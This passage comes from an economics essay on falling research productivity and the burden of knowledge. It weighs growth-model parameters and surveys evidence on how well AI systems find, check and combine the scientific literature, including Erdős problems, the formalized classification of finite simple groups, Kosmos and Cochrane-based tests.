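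That is a reasonable argument, although the best result in a large and varied group of firms can improve while most of them get worse. A bigger problem is that research productivity still falls from year to year across the firms Klüppel and Knott study, even after they account for knowledge and research labour. A shortage of ideas that affected every firm at once would produce this kind of common decline. Their estimate is therefore better evidence that firms benefit from knowledge than that the economy isn't running out of good ideas.

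Klüppel and Knott suggest other causes for the common decline. As Almeida and colleagues summarise them, firms may have become worse at managing research, and universities may now do too much of the research, without enough development to turn it into products. Neither cause is a limit on what researchers can read.

Their estimate of λ, −0.1, is also a reason not to use φ on its own. It means that adding researchers slightly reduces the flow of new knowledge. For growth to accelerate when AI does all the research, λ + φ must exceed one. With these estimates, the sum ranges from 0.92 to 1.14, even though φ is above one throughout.

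Ang and Madsen (2015) reached a φ of 0.98 in a different way, using data for 26 countries from 1870 to 2010. Almeida and colleagues explain that Ang and Madsen's equation divides research effort by the variety of products in the economy, with population as a proxy for variety. As economies grow, researchers spread their work over more products, so research effort per product grows more slowly than total effort. On this account, a growing research workforce can produce steady growth without any fishing-out.

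The industry studies are the best evidence against this explanation. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, while the research effort behind those doublings grew nearly twentyfold, according to an essay for the OECD. Researchers were working on one kind of product the whole time, so spreading effort over more products can't explain why the doublings required so much more research, though it may explain part of the decline for the whole economy.

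Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, challenge the idea that research has become less effective. They ask why, if firms' research productivity falls by 8 to 10 percent a year, managers haven't noticed and cut their budgets. Using Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they estimate how much a firm's output rises with its accumulated research. They find that this effect has grown, and that the return on an extra dollar of accumulated research has doubled since the 1970s.

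They argue that productivity growth is slow despite these high returns because new ideas lose their value faster. In equilibrium, the return on research should cover interest, the after-tax cost of research and the rate at which its results become obsolete. Since interest rates and after-tax costs have fallen, they infer that the rate of obsolescence must have risen. They also estimate this rate separately, using firms' responses to their rivals' research spending, and again find a sharp rise.

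When research becomes obsolete faster, the same spending builds a smaller stock of useful research. If a firm spends $100 million a year and 15 percent of its stock becomes obsolete each year, the stock settles at about $670 million. At 30 percent, it settles at about $330 million. Ando and colleagues find that productivity still rises with growth in the research stock, but that obsolescence slows that growth.

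This is a plausible account of why firms' research adds less to growth than it used to, but it is less convincing as a claim about the supply of ideas. Ando and colleagues measure output by inflation-adjusted revenue, which a firm can increase by taking customers from a rival. If competition has intensified, research may be more valuable to each firm while adding less to the whole economy's productivity.

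Obsolescence in this sense also differs from losing knowledge. Ando and colleagues give the example of VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979 that had more than 18 rivals before Lotus replaced it as the market leader. VisiCalc lost its commercial value, but later programmers could still build on its ideas. Many firms were working on similar features at the same time, which is closer to the duplication that lowers λ than to a change in φ.

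Rising research budgets don't settle the matter either. A one percent improvement in productivity is worth twice as much in an economy twice as large, so firms may sensibly spend more on research even when each improvement takes more work. This happens in Charles Jones's growth model, where research effort and the difficulty of finding ideas rise together.

Patent evidence from Fort and colleagues strengthens the case against scarcer ideas. Ando and colleagues report that the response of patents to research spending rose even when Fort and colleagues weighted patents by citations or counted only breakthroughs, which makes it less likely that firms were just patenting more trivial ideas. This makes it harder to attribute the whole fall in research productivity to scarcer ideas, though it doesn't mean that researchers' reading limits caused it instead.

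### How much of the decline to assign to researchers

The only figure for the burden of knowledge is a rough one based on the growth of teams. Teams of inventors grew by 17 percent per decade, or about 1.6 percent a year, while research productivity in the economy fell by about 5 percent a year. If the burden of knowledge caused all the growth in team size, and larger teams invented no more than smaller ones had before, the burden would have reduced research productivity by about 1.6 percent a year, just under a third of the total decline.

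Both assumptions favor a large contribution from team size. Better communication probably explains some of the growth in teams, and larger teams probably produce better inventions on average. Team size therefore likely accounts for well under a third of the measured decline. Longer training adds little to the decline because research budgets don't cover most training.

But this calculation leaves out anything that people miss without forming larger teams. A specialist may never learn that someone in another field has solved the same problem, and the lost discovery won't appear in any patent or budget. In the formula φ = κs − f, research productivity falls by 1 − φ percent for every one percent rise in A, and perfect access would reduce that fall by s(1 − κ). With φ at −2.1, productivity falls by 3.1 percent. If s = 1, human limits can account for at most 1 of the 3.1, again about a third.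 If s = 3, they could account for nearly all of it. Nobody has measured s, so we can't use the historical data to put a firm upper limit on the share due to human limits.

Researchers' limits probably caused some of the decline. The visible part of their effect probably accounts for well under a third of it, and the size of the hidden part is unknown. The rest of the decline can't all be attributed to scarcer ideas, because duplication, rivalry and badly managed research could each have contributed.

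Teams kept growing as knowledge accumulated, so removing the need for them could raise φ as well as the level of output. Even if the need for larger teams caused a full third of the decline, and AI researchers eliminated that third, φ would rise only from −2.1 to about −1.1. With λ = 1, the returns parameter r would rise from 0.32 to about 0.48, but growth driven by AI research alone would still slow down.

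## How much of the literature AI systems can put to use

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other. One set described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, keeps platelets from clumping and relaxes blood vessels. The other described Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers close up, and reported that patients tended to have viscous blood, clumping platelets and over-reactive vessels. Using only these published findings, Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

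Reading the literature produced only a hypothesis. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it alongside another disease.

If the literature contains many connections like this one, researchers who could read all of it could draw on a large store of unused knowledge. Historical data can't show how large that store is, but AI systems' work with the literature so far gives some idea.

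### Four steps from text to use

To use past research, an AI system needs the text, either in its training data or in a library it can search. It then has to find the passages relevant to a problem, judge whether they are right, and combine them into something new.

A simple formula shows why the steps matter for the access exponent κ. Let K be the knowledge a system can use and A the whole stock:

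K = A × h × f × j × c

The share of the stock that the system has is h, f is the share of this that it finds when relevant, j is the share of what it finds that it judges correctly, and c is the share of what it judges correctly that it can combine with other knowledge. If all four shares stay constant as A grows, κ is 1. If f falls in proportion to A^(−0.3) and c in proportion to A^(−0.2), κ is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. Perfect search would then raise κ to 0.8. But if f is 20 percent regardless of the size of the literature, perfect search would make usable knowledge five times as large without changing κ.

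Training mainly serves the first step. It adjusts a model's parameters to predict an enormous amount of text, which leaves the model with a compressed memory that covers widely discussed facts well but rare ones unevenly. The memory includes nothing published after training ended.

Search tools fill those gaps by fetching the papers themselves. The University of Washington reports that OpenScholar, a model it developed with the Allen Institute for AI, searches 45 million papers and cites sources as accurately as human experts do. Scientists preferred its answers to the experts' answers 51 percent of the time. For such questions, finding and citing papers is no longer a serious obstacle.

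Long inputs help most with judging and combining, because they let a model compare many sources directly. But performance tends to fall as the input grows, especially when the question and the relevant passage use different words. *NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, tested this with questions such as which character had been to a certain city, when the text said only that someone lived beside a landmark there. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 percent on short texts to 69.7 percent on texts of 32,000 tokens, roughly 25,000 words. Connecting fish oil to Raynaud's required a harder version of the same skill, linking passages that use different words.

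This limit has eased quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic reported results on a test that hides eight similar passages in up to a million tokens of text and asks the model to reproduce a particular one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier. But a million tokens hold only around a hundred scientific papers, so a system still has to choose which hundred to compare. Reproducing a passage is also much easier than working out what it implies for another.

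### Patel's question

Interviewing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel said that models had memorised nearly everything people had written but hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He found this puzzling because he thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two known facts pointed to a cure.

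Amodei admitted to not having a full answer, but suggested that models already knew a great deal of biology and were close to being skilled enough to put it together. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), Cowen was less sure, and passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

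Other replies blame the way people run the models. The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, points out that a model doesn't learn from its work after training and does nothing between requests, whereas people's minds keep wandering over what they know. Gwern proposes a background process in which one model looks for links between randomly chosen pairs of facts and a second discards the dull ones. The software engineer Goedecke thinks models lack the surrounding software that would get them to produce new ideas. Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, is more pessimistic, arguing in a report reposted on Slashdot that models fill in the blanks between existing facts and don't question them.

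Wolf's objection doesn't explain the puzzle, because Swanson's discovery also filled a gap between existing facts. Gwern's explanation fits better, and it implies that people tend to overlook how much searching it takes to make use of wide reading, since almost all pairs of facts are useless. A library of 45 million papers contains about a quadrillion pairs of papers, and a system that compared a million pairs every second would need about 32 years. Gwern guesses that such undirected searching could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use of a model. Swanson avoided most of the search by looking for papers that shared intermediate terms, such as blood viscosity, but that only works for someone who has guessed which terms matter.

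Patel's comparison may also be too generous to people. Thousands of doctors knew about Raynaud's and many researchers were studying fish oil, yet no one noticed the connection in the literature until someone went looking for links of this kind.

AI systems have since made discoveries. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* describes two from February 2026. GPT-5.2 spotted a pattern in the formulas for how gluons scatter, a subject physicists had studied for 40 years, and Anthropic's Claude solved a graph theory problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been unable to solve. But wide reading contributed little to either result. GPT-5.2 generalised from a set of calculations, and Claude kept trying constructions until one worked. Neither connected two distant literatures, which is what Patel had asked about.

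### Solutions that mathematicians had forgotten

In one group of cases, an AI system helped almost entirely by finding solutions that had already been published. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that records which remain open. In October 2025, researchers using GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. One, number 339, had been solved about twenty years earlier. An OpenAI executive announced the results as if GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Bloom objected that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

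The correction made the result less impressive as mathematics but more relevant to access. Ten solutions were already in published papers, but the person who kept the list couldn't use them. Keyword searches miss such papers because authors may state the result in different terms or prove it while proving something else. GPT-5 recognised that the papers answered the questions on the list.

Google DeepMind tried to solve Erdős problems on a larger scale with Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research. According to cpwalker, DeepMind analyzed 200 candidate solutions and found that 68.5 percent were fundamentally flawed and only 6.5 percent, or 13, correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. DeepMind then found that most of the problems these 13 solved already had published answers. Many of these problems were open because they were obscure rather than hard.

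According to the same work, it is hard to measure what reading contributes because a model can reproduce a proof from its training data without knowing where the proof came from. An apparently original solution may therefore have been retrieved, and only a thorough literature search can show whether it was.

By March 2026, AI tools had helped resolve about fifty Erdős problems, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, whom cpwalker cites. Tao put the success rate for any one problem at 1 to 2 percent. Even that rate was useful, because a thousand cheap attempts would produce 10 to 20 solutions, though most of the work was sorting them from the failures. AI systems have become much stronger at mathematics since then.

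Each forgotten solution can be recovered only once. After a system has matched the existing papers to the existing problems, new matches appear only as fast as mathematicians publish results that others overlook. The first search therefore brings mostly a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

### Checking a proof too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and the classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of every finite group. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. They announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one known gap remained until 2004, and closing it took another 1,221 pages.

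In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how it translated the theorem's whole proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, equivalent to about 625 pages of the original proof a day.

The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34, or about one for every 440 pages, needed more substantial attention. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, a proof from 1986 relied on a claim that is false for a particular group. Axiom repaired the argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the leading experts on the classification, by proving a new theorem based on a theory that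 Solomon had published in 1976.

It was essential for the agents to read widely, but mainly so they could judge what they read. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books on the project page for *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. An error in one of them might go unnoticed until someone tried to use its conclusion in another. But the agents knew from the start which theorem they had to prove, and Axiom gave them an initial plan of the proof. The repair is a small example of combining old results to make a new one, with human experts involved.

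A slightly earlier project at Tsinghua University shows how much of this work consists of making sources compatible. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes the project's system, FormaTheoria, which starts from the scattered original papers and itself works out how their results depend on one another. The number of sources it will need isn't known in advance. Authors define the same term differently and leave out conditions that specialists would take for granted. For four of the classification's main theorems, FormaTheoria worked through 1,037 pages from 15 books and papers and produced more than 994,000 lines of checked mathematics in about seven months. One of the four, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had previously taken 15 people six years to formalise.

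The final network contained 30,298 mathematical statements, more than any person could keep in mind, and its longest chain of dependence ran through 458 of them. The proof checker Lean lets the system trust a result it proved months earlier without checking it again, so the share of results it judges correctly doesn't have to fall as the project grows. This is the best evidence that AI could keep past knowledge from becoming harder to use as it accumulates, but only mathematics and parts of computer science have a checker this reliable.

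### Reading and data in biology

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that alternates between searching the literature and analysing data for up to 12 hours. A scientist supplies the research objective and the dataset. The system reads an average of 1,500 full papers per run, which would take a person about 375 hours at 15 minutes each.

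Kosmos reads 1,500 papers by dividing them among about 36 separate agent runs, each covering roughly 40, so no single agent has the details of all of them. Earlier systems lost coherence after too many steps. Mitchener and colleagues address this by having the agents write summaries into a shared record, which the system consults when it plans further work.

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4 percent accurate. The rate was 85.5 percent for statements based on data analysis, 82.1 percent for those about the literature, and 57.9 percent for those that interpreted the two together. These percentages imply that the last group contained only 19 statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically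 important ones.

One of Kosmos's findings resembles Swanson's. In gene-activity data from ageing mice, Kosmos found a decline in a family of enzymes in the part of the brain where Alzheimer's damage first appears. Published work showed that these enzymes keep a certain molecule on the inside of the cell membrane, and that immune cells destroy neurons that expose it. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons there expose the molecule, which marks them for destruction. The researchers who had collected the data hadn't thought of this. A dataset from another laboratory showed a smaller decline in the same enzymes.

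The system had to read papers to make that discovery, but it isn't clear that it had to read widely. The new information came from the data. The role of the exposed molecule was already well established, so the system needed the right few papers more than it needed 1,500.

### Drawing conclusions from many studies

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems find, judge and combine studies in a single task. They took questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect all the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a conclusion. The AI systems had to answer these questions using a search engine and a library of papers. In the strictest version, software blocked the finished review and anything published after it, so the systems couldn't look up the answer.

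The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's statements that the review supports, reduced if any statements contradict the review. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the system covers. The table gives average scores on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended.

| System | From memory | With search, review blocked | With search, review available |
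|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Letting systems search the underlying studies barely improved their answers compared with answering from memory, and it made two of the three models' answers worse. Systems improved most when they could find the conclusion experts had already written. In the logs of 20 attempts, Jung and colleagues found synthesis errors in 18 and retrieval errors in 6. Systems described very uncertain evidence as firm, or gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

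Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 with the reviews blocked, while the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers. That gap overstates how far AI is behind people, because nobody measured how well a second team of experts would do without seeing the review. The two doctors who labelled a sample of statements agreed on only 69 percent of the judgements about precision. The scoring also counts a true statement against a system if the review leaves it out.

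The order of difficulty is still convincing. More reading added little for these systems because they couldn't weigh what they had read. In the formula for usable knowledge, raising h and f has limited value while j and c are low.

### Knowledge that isn't in the literature

Even an AI system that read the literature perfectly would lack some of the knowledge researchers need. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei described laboratory knowledge that appears in no textbook, such as recognising from the way a procedure fails that the temperature was too low. People learn this by doing the work. cpwalker gives the historical example of Hans Christian Ørsted, who saw a compass needle move near an electric current during a lecture in 1820 and knew electrical equipment well enough to realise that it mattered.

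Failed attempts usually go unpublished. FormaTheoria recorded the routes that hadn't worked so that it wouldn't try them again, and any organisation that runs many AI researchers could do the same. This might improve on current practice more than faster reading would, because a failed experiment would then inform every later one. But the record would help only the organisation that kept it, unless that organisation had a reason to share it.

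Companies also hide their successes. Amodei said that Anthropic shares the techniques that make its training more efficient only with staff who need to know them. An AI system inside such a company could perhaps read everything the company knows, but one outside could read only what the company published. If companies respond to better AI readers by publishing less, the share of knowledge that any one system can have, h, could fall even as search improves.

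Wrong papers are a different problem, because the text is available but misleading. A system that reads ten times as much also reads ten times as many errors. The classification proof contained 34 notable errors after decades of expert attention, even though a careful reader can in principle check a mathematical proof from the text alone. In experimental fields, papers often don't include enough information to tell whether a result is right.

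Some answers don't exist in the literature yet. When Kosmos studied how cooling protects the brain, it tried to rule out one explanation for a rise in certain molecules. The dataset included the molecules' levels at only a single moment. Settling the matter required measurements over time, which Kosmos could not have found by reading.

### Which fields stand to gain most

Wider reading helps most where a field's papers contain most of the relevant evidence, where useful results are scattered among groups that don't read each other's work, and where researchers can easily test a proposed connection. Easy testing matters more as AI produces more proposals. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. As cpwalker argues, training helps explain the gap. Developers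 can automatically reward a model for a correct proof, but judging what a surprising result means takes experts, who often disagree.

Mathematics meets all three conditions best. Its old results stay valid, its proofs are written out, and a computer can check them. Theoretical computer science is similar. Machine-learning research can also be tested quickly, but companies keep many of its results secret.

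Data-rich parts of biology come next, particularly genetics, where a system can test an idea against public datasets within hours. Existing papers are of little help to a physicist who needs data from a new detector. Agrawal and colleagues also expect the gains from AI to differ between data-rich biology and parts of physics that have few anomalies to explain, and they think human judgment matters most where data are sparse.

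Medicine probably has the largest store of unconnected findings, as Swanson's example suggests, but researchers there can't use them as quickly. An AI system could propose a thousand new uses for existing drugs in a day, but each would still need a trial like the one for fish oil. In medicine, wider reading helps mainly by improving the choice of which trials to run, and the Cochrane results suggest that AI is still weak at the judgement this requires.

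## Whether science done with AI draws on more past work or less

AI systems can find and use more of the literature than a person can, but fields won't necessarily draw on more of it. Papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, yet scientists who write with language models cite more varied literature. Both findings can be true because they involve different AI tools and different measures.

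### A narrower range of topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They left out computer science and mathematics, where most of the papers that develop AI methods appear. They trained BERT, a language model, to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the paper used AI. On papers that experts had labelled, BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed AI papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

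Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years earlier. These figures probably overstate how much AI helped, because prolific scientists have more chances to publish an AI paper. If AI papers were spread at random, someone with 30 papers would have a 20 percent chance of having written at least one, compared with 0.75 percent for someone with a single paper. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

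The study measured the range of topics by using a second language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less of this space than samples of other papers. AI papers clustered in areas with plentiful data, and a topic's popularity and funding priority explained little of this clustering.

This compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Any set of papers that share a method would probably cover fewer topics than the rest. The pull towards data-rich areas is more concerning, because if researchers all work in those areas, they make little use of what is known about others.

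Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cite each other 22 percent less often when that work used AI. Researchers may be using the same AI results without building on one another's work, which would weaken the standing-on-shoulders effect. But papers that cite an AI paper also cover slightly more topics, so some have less reason to cite each other.

Hao and colleagues report, as evidence of duplication, that the most similar pairs of papers that don't cite each other are much closer in subject than the most similar pairs that do. But there were about ten times as many non-citing pairs, so that group was more likely to include extremely close ones by chance.

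### More varied references

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, learned which words it favoured, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They then compared authors before and after their first AI-assisted abstract, using similar authors who hadn't used AI as controls.

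After adopting AI, authors were 11.9 percent more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.34 percent lower citation impact, perhaps partly because newer papers have had less time to collect citations.

An AI-assisted abstract shows that its author wrote with a language model, but not that the author searched with one. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore also used records of 246 million views and downloads of preprints. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. After that, compared with people arriving from Google, people arriving from Bing opened books 26.3 percent more often, and the works they opened were newer and less cited. This is better evidence because Microsoft, not the authors, chose the date, although the chatbot may have attracted different people to Bing.

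These results go against the prediction in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) that AI agents will favour well-known methods and highly cited papers. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also reports more references on more varied topics in AI-assisted papers, but warns that some of these citations may be superficial. Authors can cite a paper without making much use of it, so although language models seem to help scientists find past work, the evidence doesn't show that scientists combine it any better.

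### How both findings can hold

Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' study analysed data. The most common methods included convolutional neural networks, which are often used on images. Most of the period it covered came before ChatGPT. Kusumegi and colleagues studied chatbots that help people search and write. A biologist could use a neural network on a well-studied group of proteins and still cite a wider literature when writing up the results.

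Individual scientists could also read more papers while science as a whole draws on fewer. If ten researchers each read 30 papers and no two read the same one, together they draw on 300. If a chatbot led all ten to the same 60 papers, each would read twice as many, but the group would draw on only a fifth as many. The shift towards less-cited work makes such extreme convergence unlikely, but Kusumegi and colleagues didn't measure how much of the literature scientists use collectively.

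Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied whole fields using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed almost constant in mathematics and physics. It narrowed in computer science, but that trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Most of the apparent sharp narrowing in health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions, and the narrowing largely disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock terms.

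The number of references per paper grew in every field. Growth sped up in health and life sciences and levelled off in computer science and physics. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers have begun using language models for literature reviews, but they didn't test this. Their measure of topics could miss a modest narrowing, because two randomly chosen papers already score as having almost nothing in common.

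### Whether smaller teams mean a lighter burden

Research teams have grown partly because no one person knows enough to do the work alone. If AI supplies the missing knowledge, teams should get smaller.

*This Time Is Different* (2026) covers 4.8 million papers from 1950 to 2024 that mention AI terms in their titles or abstracts. Papers that mentioned generative AI tools such as ChatGPT were about half as likely to have an author from a computer science department as papers that mentioned the underlying algorithms. They also had fewer authors, with an average of 3.05 compared with 4.32. The paper suggests that generative AI may be reversing the long rise in team size.

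This design can't show that, because it compares two kinds of AI paper instead of following teams before and after they adopted AI. The tools were relatively more common in the social sciences, where teams tend to be small anyway. And a paper with "ChatGPT" in its title may be about ChatGPT, whether or not the authors used it in their research.

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had 19 percent fewer authors than other papers, and junior scientists accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. AI may have done work that junior scientists would otherwise have done, or AI papers may rely more on existing data, which takes fewer people to analyse than to collect.

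Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, used a stronger design, following 2,279 lead researchers and their preprints through December 2025. Within each field, Fourie compared researchers whose earlier work was mostly computational, and so easier for AI to automate, with those who did more physical experiments. As AI improved, the number of authors per paper didn't change detectably more for one group than the other. The estimated difference was 0.19 with a standard error of 0.26, so there could still be an effect in either direction. Fourie thinks it was too early to see one. In a survey from early 2026, only 20 percent of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, and use had surged only in late December 2025.

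Fourie also cites Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), who link AI use to larger teams. In Fourie's model, AI could first enlarge teams and then shrink them, because cheaper research lets a laboratory take on more projects while AI does a growing share of the work. With Fourie's benchmark values, where AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, a laboratory employs 2.2 times as many people under its leader once AI does half the tasks. Employment peaks at about 6.5 times the original level when AI does 93 percent of the tasks, then falls to zero as AI takes over the rest. Teams could therefore grow because research has become cheaper, even if the burden of knowledge has become lighter.

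Changes within teams are also hard to interpret. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, analyzed statements of who did what in 117,211 PLOS ONE papers. After ChatGPT's release, fewer authors took part in each task than the earlier trend predicted, especially in newly formed teams. A lighter burden would have this effect, but it should also let people do more of a project themselves, and each author instead did a narrower range of tasks. Since everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, other changes after 2022 could have contributed to both trends.

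Even a clear fall in team size wouldn't show that φ had risen. If scientific teams grow as fast as teams of inventors did, at 17 percent per decade, a 19 percent cut would undo about 14 years of growth. If teams then kept growing at the old rate, AI would have had only a level effect. With an exponent effect, team size would grow more slowly from then on as knowledge accumulated.

### When condensing knowledge slows research

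Mi and colleagues show how AI could make researchers less productive by condensing what they read. In their model, people work from refined knowledge, x, which is the knowledge stock divided by AI's capability. Research productivity, the growth that each researcher adds, is

f(x) = F exp(au − bu²), where u = ln(x/x₀)

F is a constant and x₀ is a reference level. The a term represents the benefit of having more past ideas to work with, and the b term represents the burden of taking them in. Productivity rises with refined knowledge until u reaches a/(2b), then falls as people become overloaded.

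If people have far too little refined knowledge, faster AI progress eventually gives them more of it and raises their productivity. If they are overloaded, faster progress condenses the material further, which also helps. Between these extremes, people could still use more refined knowledge, but faster AI progress leaves them with less. Mi and colleagues call this the AI trap.

For example, suppose that a = 6, b = 4, and ν, which links the knowledge stock to productivity, stays at 0.5, with a 3 percent discount rate and logarithmic utility. Refined knowledge starts 5 percent below its ideal level. If AI's capability then grows 1.4 percent a year instead of 1 percent, refined knowledge ends up 12 percent below the ideal and research productivity falls by about 6 percent. Long-run economic growth still rises from 2 to 2.8 percent a year, but this 40 percent increase requires 48 percent more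 researchers.

The trap depends on the model's assumptions about condensing. In the model, doubling AI's capability halves the refined knowledge that people get from a given stock, and the AI never gets better at choosing what to keep. An AI system that discarded mostly useless material would ease the burden with much less loss of knowledge.

Mi and colleagues also assume that only human brains can create new ideas. This is no longer true in mathematics, where AI systems have proved new results. An AI mathematician can work from the original papers without needing a version condensed for people. The trap is more plausible in fields where people still decide what to study after reading an AI summary.

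### Copies that pursue the same ideas

AI could also lower λ, the research-effort exponent, by increasing duplication. Copies of one model that have read the same texts may all favour the same ideas. In the table, each researcher picks an idea at random, either from a full list of 1,000 equally good ideas or from the same 50 favourites on that list.

| | Choosing from all 1,000 ideas | Choosing from the same 50 |
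|---|---|---|
| Ideas that 100 researchers cover | 95 | 43 |
| Ideas that 1,000 researchers cover | 632 | 50 |
| Average λ between the two | 0.82 | 0.06 |

A smaller fall in λ could still cancel a gain from better access. With λ at 0.6, raising φ from 0.3 to 0.5 makes AI-driven growth accelerate. But if λ falls to 0.43 at the same time, r stays at 0.86 and growth still slows.

An organisation that runs all the copies could avoid most of this waste by giving each one a different idea. A thousand copies would then cover all 1,000 ideas, which people working for rival institutions could hardly manage. Similar copies are more likely to duplicate each other's work when they serve separate organisations that keep their plans secret.

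Researchers disagree about how alike AI systems' ideas are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replies that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and that a fairer test would compare these answers with other answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.

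Tests on more technical work have found less convergence. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. The submissions became more alike in their literal text, but Burtch found no evidence that programmers' approaches did. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes the methods of agents that carried out whole studies as diverse. But Kaggle contestants all work on a problem someone else has set, so the similarity of their methods is little evidence of whether AI researchers would choose the same problems, which is where duplication could waste the most effort.

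Competition could also push researchers towards similar work, even if their AI systems had different ideas. In the model from *Bridging Distant Ideas*, firms eventually return to familiar combinations because AI helps rivals replace each innovation sooner, and the shorter period of profit makes risky, distant combinations less attractive.

### A literature that grows faster

AI also adds to the literature that researchers have to search. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints than similar authors who hadn't. If all scientists raised their output by 36 percent, the number of papers published each year would grow by as much as it normally does in just under four years, at 8.5 percent a year.

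Some conferences have grown much faster than that. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665, even after the conference limited each author to five submissions and required a 20-to-30-minute video explaining each paper. The committee also reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Authors often send rejected papers to another conference, so these counts may overstate how fast the literature is growing.

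The extra papers may also be less useful. The STOC committee expects many more mediocre papers, and warns that AI lets authors make progress on important problems without understanding them. If the number of papers doubled but the number of useful results rose by only 50%, someone reading papers at random would find 25% fewer useful results for the same effort.

Readers can also no longer rely on complex writing as a sign that a paper is worth reading. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. If readers respond by relying more on famous authors and papers they already know, citations in large fields could become more concentrated than Chu and Evans found, even as AI makes obscure work easier to find.

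AI systems can read the additional papers, but they struggled to judge and combine evidence in the tests on Cochrane reviews. In theoretical computer science, proof checkers could remove many of the incorrect papers, but they wouldn't show which of the correct ones are worth building on.

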